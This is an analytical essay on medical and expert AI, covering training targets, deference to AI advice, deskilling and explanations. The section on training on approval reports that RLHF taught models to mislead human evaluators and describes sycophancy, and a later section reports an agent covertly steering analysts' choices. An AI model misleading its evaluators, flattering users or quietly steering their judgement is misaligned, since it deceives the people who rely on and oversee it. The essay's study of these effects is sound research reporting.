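The network had found signs of pain in the X-rays that the grades do not record. More than half of the racial disparity remained, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result when it credits the network with eliminating the disparity. Most of the variation in pain also remained unexplained. But a network trained only to reproduce the grades could not have reduced the disparity this much, however many radiologists graded each image.

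The improvement came from diverse training data as well as the new training target. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. The radiologists' judgements were a poor final target, but they were still useful in training. The network also had to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features they had noted, which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the X-ray.

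The difference could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, 22% of Black patients' knees could qualify for surgery, up from 11%. The study could not show whether these patients would benefit from surgery. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee the network was using, so surgeons would have a better score without knowing what it was based on.

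### Learning from what doctors order

A system trained on outcomes can still inherit human judgement through its inputs. Much of a medical record describes what doctors decided to do, which reveals what they suspected. For example, when a white blood cell count is taken at an unusual time, such as the middle of the night, somebody was worried enough to order it then. Patients with a normal count from such a time are less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

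Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how much a model can learn from such clues. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals and gave their models basic facts about each patient and admission, plus the list of charges from the first day. The charges record that the hospital ran a troponin test or gave an aspirin, but not any test result, vital sign or doctor's note. The researchers compared their models with published ones that had the full electronic record. The figures below give the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not:

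| Outcome | Charges only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A model without the patients' test results therefore performed almost as well as models that had them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suspect that many risk models are detecting the doctor's own suspicion and expressing it as a number.

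It is debatable how close the two sets of models were in accuracy. For deaths, the charges model put the wrong patient first in 11% of pairs and the full-record model in 5%, a large difference on a ward. The models also came from different hospitals, although this and the missing hours of data probably made the charges model less accurate. The result shows that doctors' orders contain most of the predictive information, but it doesn't prove that the full-record models rely on them.

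If models respond to doctors' orders, their advice could be worse than useless to the doctors who placed those orders. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules out the clot, but a model that responds to the order still reports a high risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the model's estimate, when it reflects only the doctor's earlier worry. This is an extreme case of the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe.

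Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues still see good uses for such models. A hospital manager can use a forecast based on doctors' suspicions to estimate how many beds the wards will need next week. They propose that before a model is used to guide a doctor's decision about one patient, it should beat the figures in the left-hand column by using information the doctor has not already acted on.

### Medical language models

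Language models learn about medicine mainly from text, much of which records what experts think. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that such models learn too little from what happened to patients after treatment. US doctors, by contrast, spend years in a hospital residency watching treatments succeed and fail. Kaul and Khurshid examined the training data of general medical models released since 2023 and found many publications, guidelines and exam questions, and often real patient notes and scans. The only models they found that had trained on both treatments and their outcomes were small ones that process sequences of medical events instead of language.

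The tests for these models have the same weakness. A recent review covered 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 dealt at least nominally with treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 89% of those 789 used guidelines or human opinion as the standard of correctness. Only 16 were reusable tests that used real outcomes to assess treatment decisions.

Their example of what can go wrong is HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which one language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers of others. OpenAI compared the grader with clinicians and concluded that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether the answer was free of factual errors in 5,105 examples, and all three agreed on 66% of them. If they were right about those and GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the others, its accuracy was 66% and the clinicians' was about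 88%. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the clinicians' accuracy was 78.5%. The agreement figures fit both possibilities, so they are very weak evidence of whether the grader is accurate.

Experts may also give more conventional answers when grading than when treating patients. In a later version of the test, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that doctors follow guidelines in only 55–60% of their care. Some of that difference is error or ignorance, which no developer should want to copy, but some of it is doctors adapting to the patient, and a model trained and graded on textbook answers will not learn to do that.

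In one case, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure often failed to take her five medicines. One drug, diltiazem, was making her legs swell. Her doctors had treated the swelling with a second drug, furosemide, which worsened her low potassium. A physician who recognised this chain replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified her pills, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, gave a guideline-based plan that raised the furosemide and added two more drugs. Guidelines describe how to treat heart failure but seldom how to undo an earlier treatment.

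A few cases chosen to make a point cannot show how often this happens. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records and test whether they can predict the results of randomised trials, which is also harder than it sounds. A record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a model may wrongly learn that the drug kills people. This is the selective-labels problem again, with treatments instead of tests. Randomised trials avoid it, which is why Kaul and Khurshid want them for testing, but most trials measure average effects and exclude patients with several illnesses, like the woman in their example.

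### Training on approval

Besides training language models to imitate text, companies ask people to rate the models' answers, then adjust the models to get higher ratings. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards an answer for seeming right to the evaluator. When the evaluator can easily check the answer, the surest way for a model to get a high rating is to answer correctly. When checking is hard, a model can also get a higher rating by making a wrong answer more convincing.

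*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models are now old and the evaluators were short of time, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but the incentive to persuade remains wherever people reward answers they cannot check.

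Training a model on human approval produces a different kind of error from training it to imitate people. A model that imitates a doctor misses what the doctor misses, while one trained to satisfy the doctor learns which mistakes the doctor will not notice and which opinions the doctor likes to hear. Telling people what they like to hear is known as sycophancy. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested for it in business advice. The study used 30 management scenarios and gave four models from 2025, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, instructions that rested on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. The differences suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy, though the experiment did not investigate whether human ratings had caused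 it.

A sycophantic adviser does the most harm when a manager or doctor most needs advice, which is when their first idea is wrong. Agreement does no harm if the idea is right, but otherwise the adviser confirms a mistake, and the person becomes more confident without having learned anything.

### When the outcome is the wrong target

Outcomes can mislead too. A hospital can record only the outcomes that somebody measures, and the ones that are easy to measure may not be the ones that matter.

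The best-known example is a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for health need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts how Obermeyer and others found the problem with this in 2019. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so hospitals spent less on them, and the program treated lower spending as a sign of better health. Correcting the error would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers studied one program at one academic hospital, but any system that predicts spending could make the same mistake.

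The program was trained to predict spending, which is a recorded fact rather than an expert's opinion, and it may have done so very well. But that spending reflected thousands of earlier human decisions about whom to see, test and treat, so the program inherited the pattern in those decisions. A doctor asked directly which patients were sickest might have given a better answer than the program.

Another danger is that a system learns to find things that can be confirmed but may not help the patient live longer or better. Software for colonoscopy can learn to find as many polyps as possible, and a biopsy can confirm each one. But some polyps grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, and removing them carries risks. Kaul and Khurshid point out that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer proved less worthwhile than doctors had expected once randomised trials measured what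 happened to patients.

The choice is therefore between expert judgements, which include errors the experts share, and recorded outcomes, which include errors from whatever process produced and recorded them. Both are imperfect measures of what people care about. The heart-attack study is persuasive because several outcomes (test results, later illness and deaths) supported the same conclusion. The spending program relied on a single poor measure.

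### A comparison that could settle it

To find out which target works better in a particular field, researchers could train two systems on the same cases and information, one to match experts' decisions and the other to predict outcomes. The comparison should also include a panel of experts, because a system that beats a single expert may only have removed random error, which a second opinion would also do.

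Scoring them is the hard part, because the researchers need cases whose outcomes are known regardless of what the experts decided. A hospital could get these by giving a safe test to a random sample of patients, including some whom doctors would have sent home. A court cannot release defendants at random, but researchers can compare lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Researchers should also score the system on an outcome closer to what matters than the one it was trained on. If it learns from blocked arteries, for example, they can check it against deaths. They should report results separately for groups that the experts may have treated differently, since an average can hide the kind of error that the knee study found.

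If the system trained on outcomes finds more patients who benefit from treatment, the experts' shared errors were causing deaths, and a system that copied them would cause more. If the system trained on the experts' judgements does as well, their errors were mostly random, or the outcome data were too poor to improve on their judgements. Goldberg's psychologists took part in a simple version of this comparison, and the formula based on diagnoses did better. Nobody can make the comparison for many of the uncertain syndromes that led Weissman and colleagues to propose imitation, because no later event reveals the right answer. Developers in those areas have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether doctors trained in different countries or traditions make the same diagnosis.

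## How far people defer to an AI's answer, and what it does to their skill

An error a system inherits from doctors harms patients only if somebody acts on it. It is hard to measure how readily professionals act on such errors, partly because many of their decisions have no right answer to check against. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes a randomised trial that avoids this problem.

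### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each analysed data on a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and the analysts had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

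On the way to a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | By their level of productivity, adjusted for other differences | By how much their productivity changed over time |
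| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Yield per hectare shows whether farms grew more, for example, while yield per unit of cost shows whether the extra crops were worth what the farms spent.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent's views were assigned.

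The coin flip makes it possible to measure deference when no answer is wrong, a case where the usual measures of over-reliance don't apply. Counting how often the analysts agreed with the agent wouldn't be enough, because an analyst who chose yield per hectare may have preferred it all along.

Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own, and the agent doesn't influence them. Half of them get an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 80% of this half agree with it. The other half get an agent that favours yield per unit of cost, and 20% of them agree. Average agreement is 50%, and it would be 50% whatever the analysts' own preferences were. Apart from chance variation, any agreement above 50% is therefore an effect of the agent.

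On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The result would be the same if they had simply taken the agent's option in 72% of decisions and made up their own minds in the other 28%, agreeing with the agent in half of those.

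### Persuaded, or just going along?

A high rate of agreement does not show that the analysts stopped thinking, because an expert can reasonably adopt a defensible option after hearing a good argument for it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

Details reported by KIberblick suggest that many participants accepted the agent's preference. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, often before the participant is likely to have had a view. This resembles anchoring, but the agent also supplied ready-made arguments. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

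Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. They switched 53 percentage points less often when it agreed, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of the switching. These cases are the closest the trial comes to the stricter measure of reliance, in which researchers know a person's answer before the advice arrives. They were fairly few because the agent usually spoke first.

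The effect was not reliably smaller among participants with more research experience, more education, a higher opinion of their own expertise or less trust in AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. With 50 participants, though, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between these groups.

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices in writing, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

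The last two figures need careful reading. A justification normally explains why a method suits the question, not who suggested it, so leaving out the agent isn't necessarily concealment or self-deception. The reasons to prefer yield per hectare are also limited, and an analyst working alone might have given the same ones, though this explains the near-verbatim repetition less well. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about their use of a diagnostic tool could have the same problem.

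The trial has several limitations. The agent was instructed to take a side, which an ordinary assistant is not. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An experienced doctor in a familiar specialty might resist more, but the trial did not test this.

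### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent's preference had much less effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, which means they followed the agent about 58% of the time instead of 86%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's preference also made participants 23 points more likely to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate of the service's effect, but this was not significant either.

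The analysts' recommendation depended heavily on the earlier choices, so they had less control over it than it might seem. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before it would extend the service. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 1%. An analyst who has accepted the first measure will recommend extending the service, and one who has accepted the second will recommend ending it, even if the agent says nothing about the recommendation itself.

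The data fit this account. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used the four coin flips for the analytical decisions to predict each participant's recommendation, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% is less reliable than the 86% because the analysis was unplanned and a prediction rule can fit 50 people partly by luck. Still, it is a good reason not to judge human control by the last step alone.

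The same thing could happen in medicine. A doctor may make the final diagnosis after software has selected which parts of the history to summarise, which earlier scan to use for comparison and which conditions to consider. Each choice may be defensible, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't object to any of them.

### Faster work, and more alike

The agent also seems to have been useful. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

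This comparison is much weaker than the rest of the trial because the coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, not who had an agent. The 11 people without the agent chose not to use it, and 55% of 11 is six people. People who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, motivation or familiarity with the software, and any of these could affect both their speed and their mistakes. The result is plausible, since the agent writes competent code quickly, but the coin flips did not test it.

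If the benefit is real, an organisation has to weigh fewer technical mistakes against less independent judgement. For a single report, the trade-off looks worthwhile. The farming cooperative would surely prefer a sound analysis to a faulty one, even if the sound one used the agent's usual measure rather than the analyst's.

The drawback appears when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preferences. If several teams analysed the cooperative's data separately, and each tossed a coin for each of the four analytical decisions, a given team would have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of making one particular set of choices. If each team instead followed the same agent 86% of the time, and the decisions were independent, its chance of making the agent's four choices would be 0.86⁴, or about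 55%.

That figure probably overstates the effect, because an agent without orders may argue less persistently for its favourites. Even so, a board that received five matching reports might take them as five independent confirmations when they were closer to one. This is the same kind of double counting that Kong and colleagues analysed for one doctor and one AI. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that AI preferences could settle scientific and policy questions this way, including in AI safety research.

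### Giving up "I don't know"

The trial in farming analysis was about choosing between good options. Sometimes the right response is to admit that one does not know, and not choose at all. A radiologist who cannot interpret a shadow can request another scan, and a doctor who cannot make a diagnosis can ask a specialist.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Randomly chosen participants had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

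The researchers picked questions that this model almost always got wrong, so people had little to gain from its help. In ordinary life, people who answer more questions with an AI's help may be acting sensibly, because the AI is often right.

Some experiments added money. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. In the table, the first pair of columns gives the share of questions that people declined to answer and the second pair gives the share that they answered correctly:

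| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
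| 4: AI answer always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they had asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically. They also gave fewer correct answers, and the number fell by more than half when no money was at stake. Some people must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out, because guessing only when they would otherwise have declined should have left the number of correct answers about the same.

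When no money was at stake, people without the AI were right 27.5% of the time across the experiments, while people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time. Both groups answered the same questions, so this comparison is cleaner evidence of over-reliance than a low *w* alone.

In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, even though answers given with the AI were wrong much more often. That combination would be especially harmful on a hospital ward, since a confident doctor has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

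Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked for the AI's advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the third experiment) and gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people more willing to decline to answer, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They did not find that weakening. In the third experiment, money raised the share of declined answers by about as many percentage points with the AI as without it. In the second, money had no clear effect on that share.

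The remaining deference cost people money. In the fourth experiment, people without AI who were playing for money answered 27% of questions correctly and 34% wrongly, which works out to a loss of about 4 cents over six questions. Those who saw the AI's answers got 14% right and 79% wrong, a loss of about 39 cents that they could have avoided by answering "I don't know" every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments don't establish this mechanism, and trust in the AI or a wish to save effort could produce the same results. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to work with serious consequences, because the participants were paid online volunteers answering film trivia, the most they could lose was 60 cents, and the AI was nearly always wrong. The researchers have not tested whether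 an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. A reliable AI would do less harm on average, but people would have even less reason to hesitate over its occasional mistakes.

### When the patients contradict the software

Unlike the film-quiz participants, doctors may see what happens to their patients, which gives them a chance to learn to distrust software that is often wrong. But in a July 2026 paper in *PLOS Digital Health*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute reported an experiment in which an AI's incorrect classifications continued to influence 223 physicians even though the patients' outcomes contradicted the AI.

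Some persistence of this kind is reasonable, because outcomes are only weak evidence of whether a single classification is right. Suppose software identifies a type of patient for whom a certain drug works, and a doctor is 90% sure that the software is right. If it is right, 70% of these patients will recover on the drug, and if it is wrong, 40% will recover anyway. The doctor treats five patients and two recover. By Bayes' rule, the doctor should still be about 78% sure. After ten patients and four recoveries in total, the figure is about 57%. A doctor who starts with strong trust in the software may therefore treat many patients before the evidence outweighs that trust, even if the doctor reasons correctly.

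The finding still weakens the hope Berger and colleagues raised that feedback would help people work better with AI. Feedback can help only if people use it to revise what the AI told them. A doctor who follows a wrong classification may also treat the patient accordingly and never see what would have happened with different treatment.

### The radiologist who overrules the software

Doctors also have to consider what happens if they reject the software's advice and are wrong. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, mock jurors considered malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They sided with the patient more often when an AI had contradicted the radiologist. They did so less often when they knew the AI's error rate.

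The error rate matters because jurors judge a radiologist in hindsight, from one bad outcome. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 brain scans, 10 show bleeding. The software flags nine of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 scans without bleeding, so only about 8% of its 108 flags are correct. A radiologist who dismisses a flag after looking carefully at the scan will usually be right. But the case that reaches court is one of the nine in which the software was right, and the jury never sees the 99 false alarms. The radiologist therefore seems careless to a juror who knows only that the software found the bleeding.

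If radiologists expect juries to reason like this, they have an incentive to act on every flag. A needless follow-up scan costs money and worries the patient but seldom leads to a lawsuit, whereas a dismissed flag leaves a written record that the patient's lawyer can use. In the accuracy formula, this pressure would raise *r* and lower *w* even if the radiologist's trust in the software stayed the same, which is one reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

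This last step is an inference, since the experiment studied jurors, not radiologists. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, and they discuss the case. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution. Hospitals could record how often a system's flags are wrong in ordinary use, so that a radiologist who overruled a flag could show how common false alarms were.

The form of help may also matter. If the software only flags a scan, the radiologist can respond only to its verdict. If it also marks the area that led to the flag, the radiologist can record that the bright patch is an old calcification and explain why it isn't a bleed. That note would help a jury as well as a colleague who reads the next scan.

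The law usually assumes that a professional who signs a report has made an independent judgement. KIberblick reports that the researchers behind the farming trial think signatures are becoming weaker evidence of such judgement. They want organisations to decide which decisions need a person's own judgement and to allow time for it. A rule that the doctor is always responsible doesn't achieve this by itself, and it may encourage the doctor to sign whatever the software recommends if overruling it is legally risky.

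### Skill when the software is off

Reliance could also affect people's work after the software is gone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

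The software was off in both groups of procedures, so the comparison measures what the doctors could find by themselves. They were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying than it would be among trainees. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The software may not have caused the fall. The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. If the later patients were healthier in some way the records did not capture, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas with no loss of skill. A heavier workload after the software arrived could have had the same effect. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that went without the software over the same months, so the researchers could not tell whether detection would have fallen anyway.

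Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without it because they had become used to waiting for a highlight on the screen. A reminder could correct careless searching within days, while a loss of skill might need retraining. To separate these possibilities, researchers could introduce the software at randomly chosen centres first, then test all the doctors on the same recorded procedures, with and without a reminder to search carefully.

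A loss of skill would also distort how hospitals judge the software. In the earlier example, a person scored 75% alone and 80.6% with an AI that was 80% accurate, a gain of 5.6 points. Suppose that after a year of relying on the AI, the person scores only 70% alone and catches fewer of its errors, so that *w* drops from 0.35 to 0.25. The assisted score falls to 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.786. The person now does worse with and without help, but the AI's apparent benefit has grown to 8.6 points. A hospital that compares assisted doctors only with the same doctors working alone would conclude that the software was becoming more valuable. To detect the decline, it needs a record of how well the doctors performed before they had the software.

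### Practice, explanation and delegation

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the colonoscopy study, though they have examined simpler tasks over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked on mathematics and reading comprehension problems, some with an AI's help and some without. The AI improved people's performance while they had it. When the researchers took it away after only about ten minutes, those who had used it did worse than the others and were more likely to give up on a problem.

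Ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so the effect must be mostly on effort or expectations. Someone who has just received complete answers may find it tedious to struggle with the next problem. So the experiment is weak evidence of lasting harm, but persistence itself matters in diagnosis. A doctor whose patient is plainly ill but has a normal scan needs to keep looking when no answer comes quickly.

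People who rely on AI while they are still learning may never acquire the skill. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a later test of how well they understood the library, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the group that wrote the code by hand averaged 67%.

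The developers who delegated the coding to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it for explanations scored much better. Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but the trial does not establish this, because it randomised access to the assistant and not how people used it. Curious or able developers may be more likely to ask why the code works, and they might have scored well with any kind of help.

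In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues assigned 628 participants to different forms of AI help to learn whether the form matters. An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one the person would probably have made and explains the difference. For instance, a trainee might attribute an older patient's sudden confusion to dementia when the AI suggests delirium. An ordinary explanation would list the signs of delirium. A contrastive one would add that dementia usually develops over months, whereas this patient's confusion began suddenly.

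People who received contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who received ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. So a system can give a verdict and still improve the user's own judgement, at least in a short experiment. The method depends on predicting the person's likely mistake, and the kind of human model that helped the chess engines support a weaker partner could also make that prediction. A model trained to imitate trainee doctors might give poor advice on its own, but a teaching system could use it to work out which misconception to address.

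## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

Explanations are usually meant to help people notice when an AI system's verdict is wrong. A doctor who can see why the software suggests pneumonia should be better able to reject a mistaken suggestion. Researchers test this by giving some people a verdict alone and others a verdict with an explanation. The explanations often make people trust the system more without necessarily making them better at rejecting its mistakes, and researchers can't distinguish these two effects if they measure only trust or overall accuracy.

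### Readier to agree, or better at judging

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a real signal from noise, and it also applies to how people judge advice. A nurse, for example, may find right advice more convincing on average but still find some wrong advice convincing. Sensitivity is how well the nurse tells right advice from wrong. The criterion is how convincing advice must be before the nurse accepts it.

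If H is the share of right advice that the nurse accepts and F is the share of wrong advice that the nurse accepts, then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A negative criterion means the nurse leans towards accepting advice.

Suppose that a hospital tries two explanations with nurses who answer yes-or-no questions:

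| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Nurse's accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Nurse's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| With an explanation that makes nurses readier to agree | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 77% | 67% |
| With an explanation that makes nurses better judges | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

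Both explanations raise the acceptance of right advice from 69% to 84%, and both improve accuracy when the AI is usually right. But the hospital could get the improvement in the middle row by telling nurses to agree with the software more often. The nurses in that row are no better at spotting the software's mistakes, and they now accept half of them. In the earlier accuracy formula, the explanation has raised *r* and lowered *w*.

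An experiment can show whether explanations help people catch wrong advice only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explained advice, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so people who agreed with all of it would have got a perfect score.

Benk and Miller (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion directly in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. (Miller also proposed evaluative AI.) They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The signal was the theme, so H was the share of real themes that people found. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation.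 Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", which may be too negative. People without the AI were very reluctant to report a theme, with a criterion of about 1.16, so a somewhat lower criterion was not necessarily worse. In medicine, a lower criterion for reporting disease is an improvement if missed cases do more harm than false alarms. The worry is that a change in screen design can shift the criterion without anyone deciding to shift it.

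### Clinicians and biased software

Jabbour and colleagues published one of the best-known medical tests of this question in *JAMA* in 2023. In their randomised experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw an AI's scores for some patients, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. Some of the AI models were accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

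Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore reduced the 11-point drop by about two points, and this difference could have been chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

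This was a fair test of the explanations, because the biased models relied on irrelevant features and the heat maps could reveal that. But to correct for the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was an odd place to look for signs of pneumonia, work out what the model might be using instead, and give the model's score less weight.

Other studies of medical images also find that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the AI's verdict rather than its explanation. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports on 116 clinicians who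 saw explanations based on the features that dermatologists themselves look for. The explanations raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. However, a later eye-tracking experiment with dermatologists found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points over AI without them.

### Four kinds of help with skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right on 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

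Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Points lost for each point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 1.7 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 1.6 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | 1.6 |

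The gains when the AI is right and the losses when it is wrong grow together, in almost constant proportion. We would expect roughly this pattern if richer explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. The language-model text still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right on only six of the 12 photographs and people had reacted the same way, those who read the text would have lost about 3.9 points and those who saw only the prediction about 3.0.

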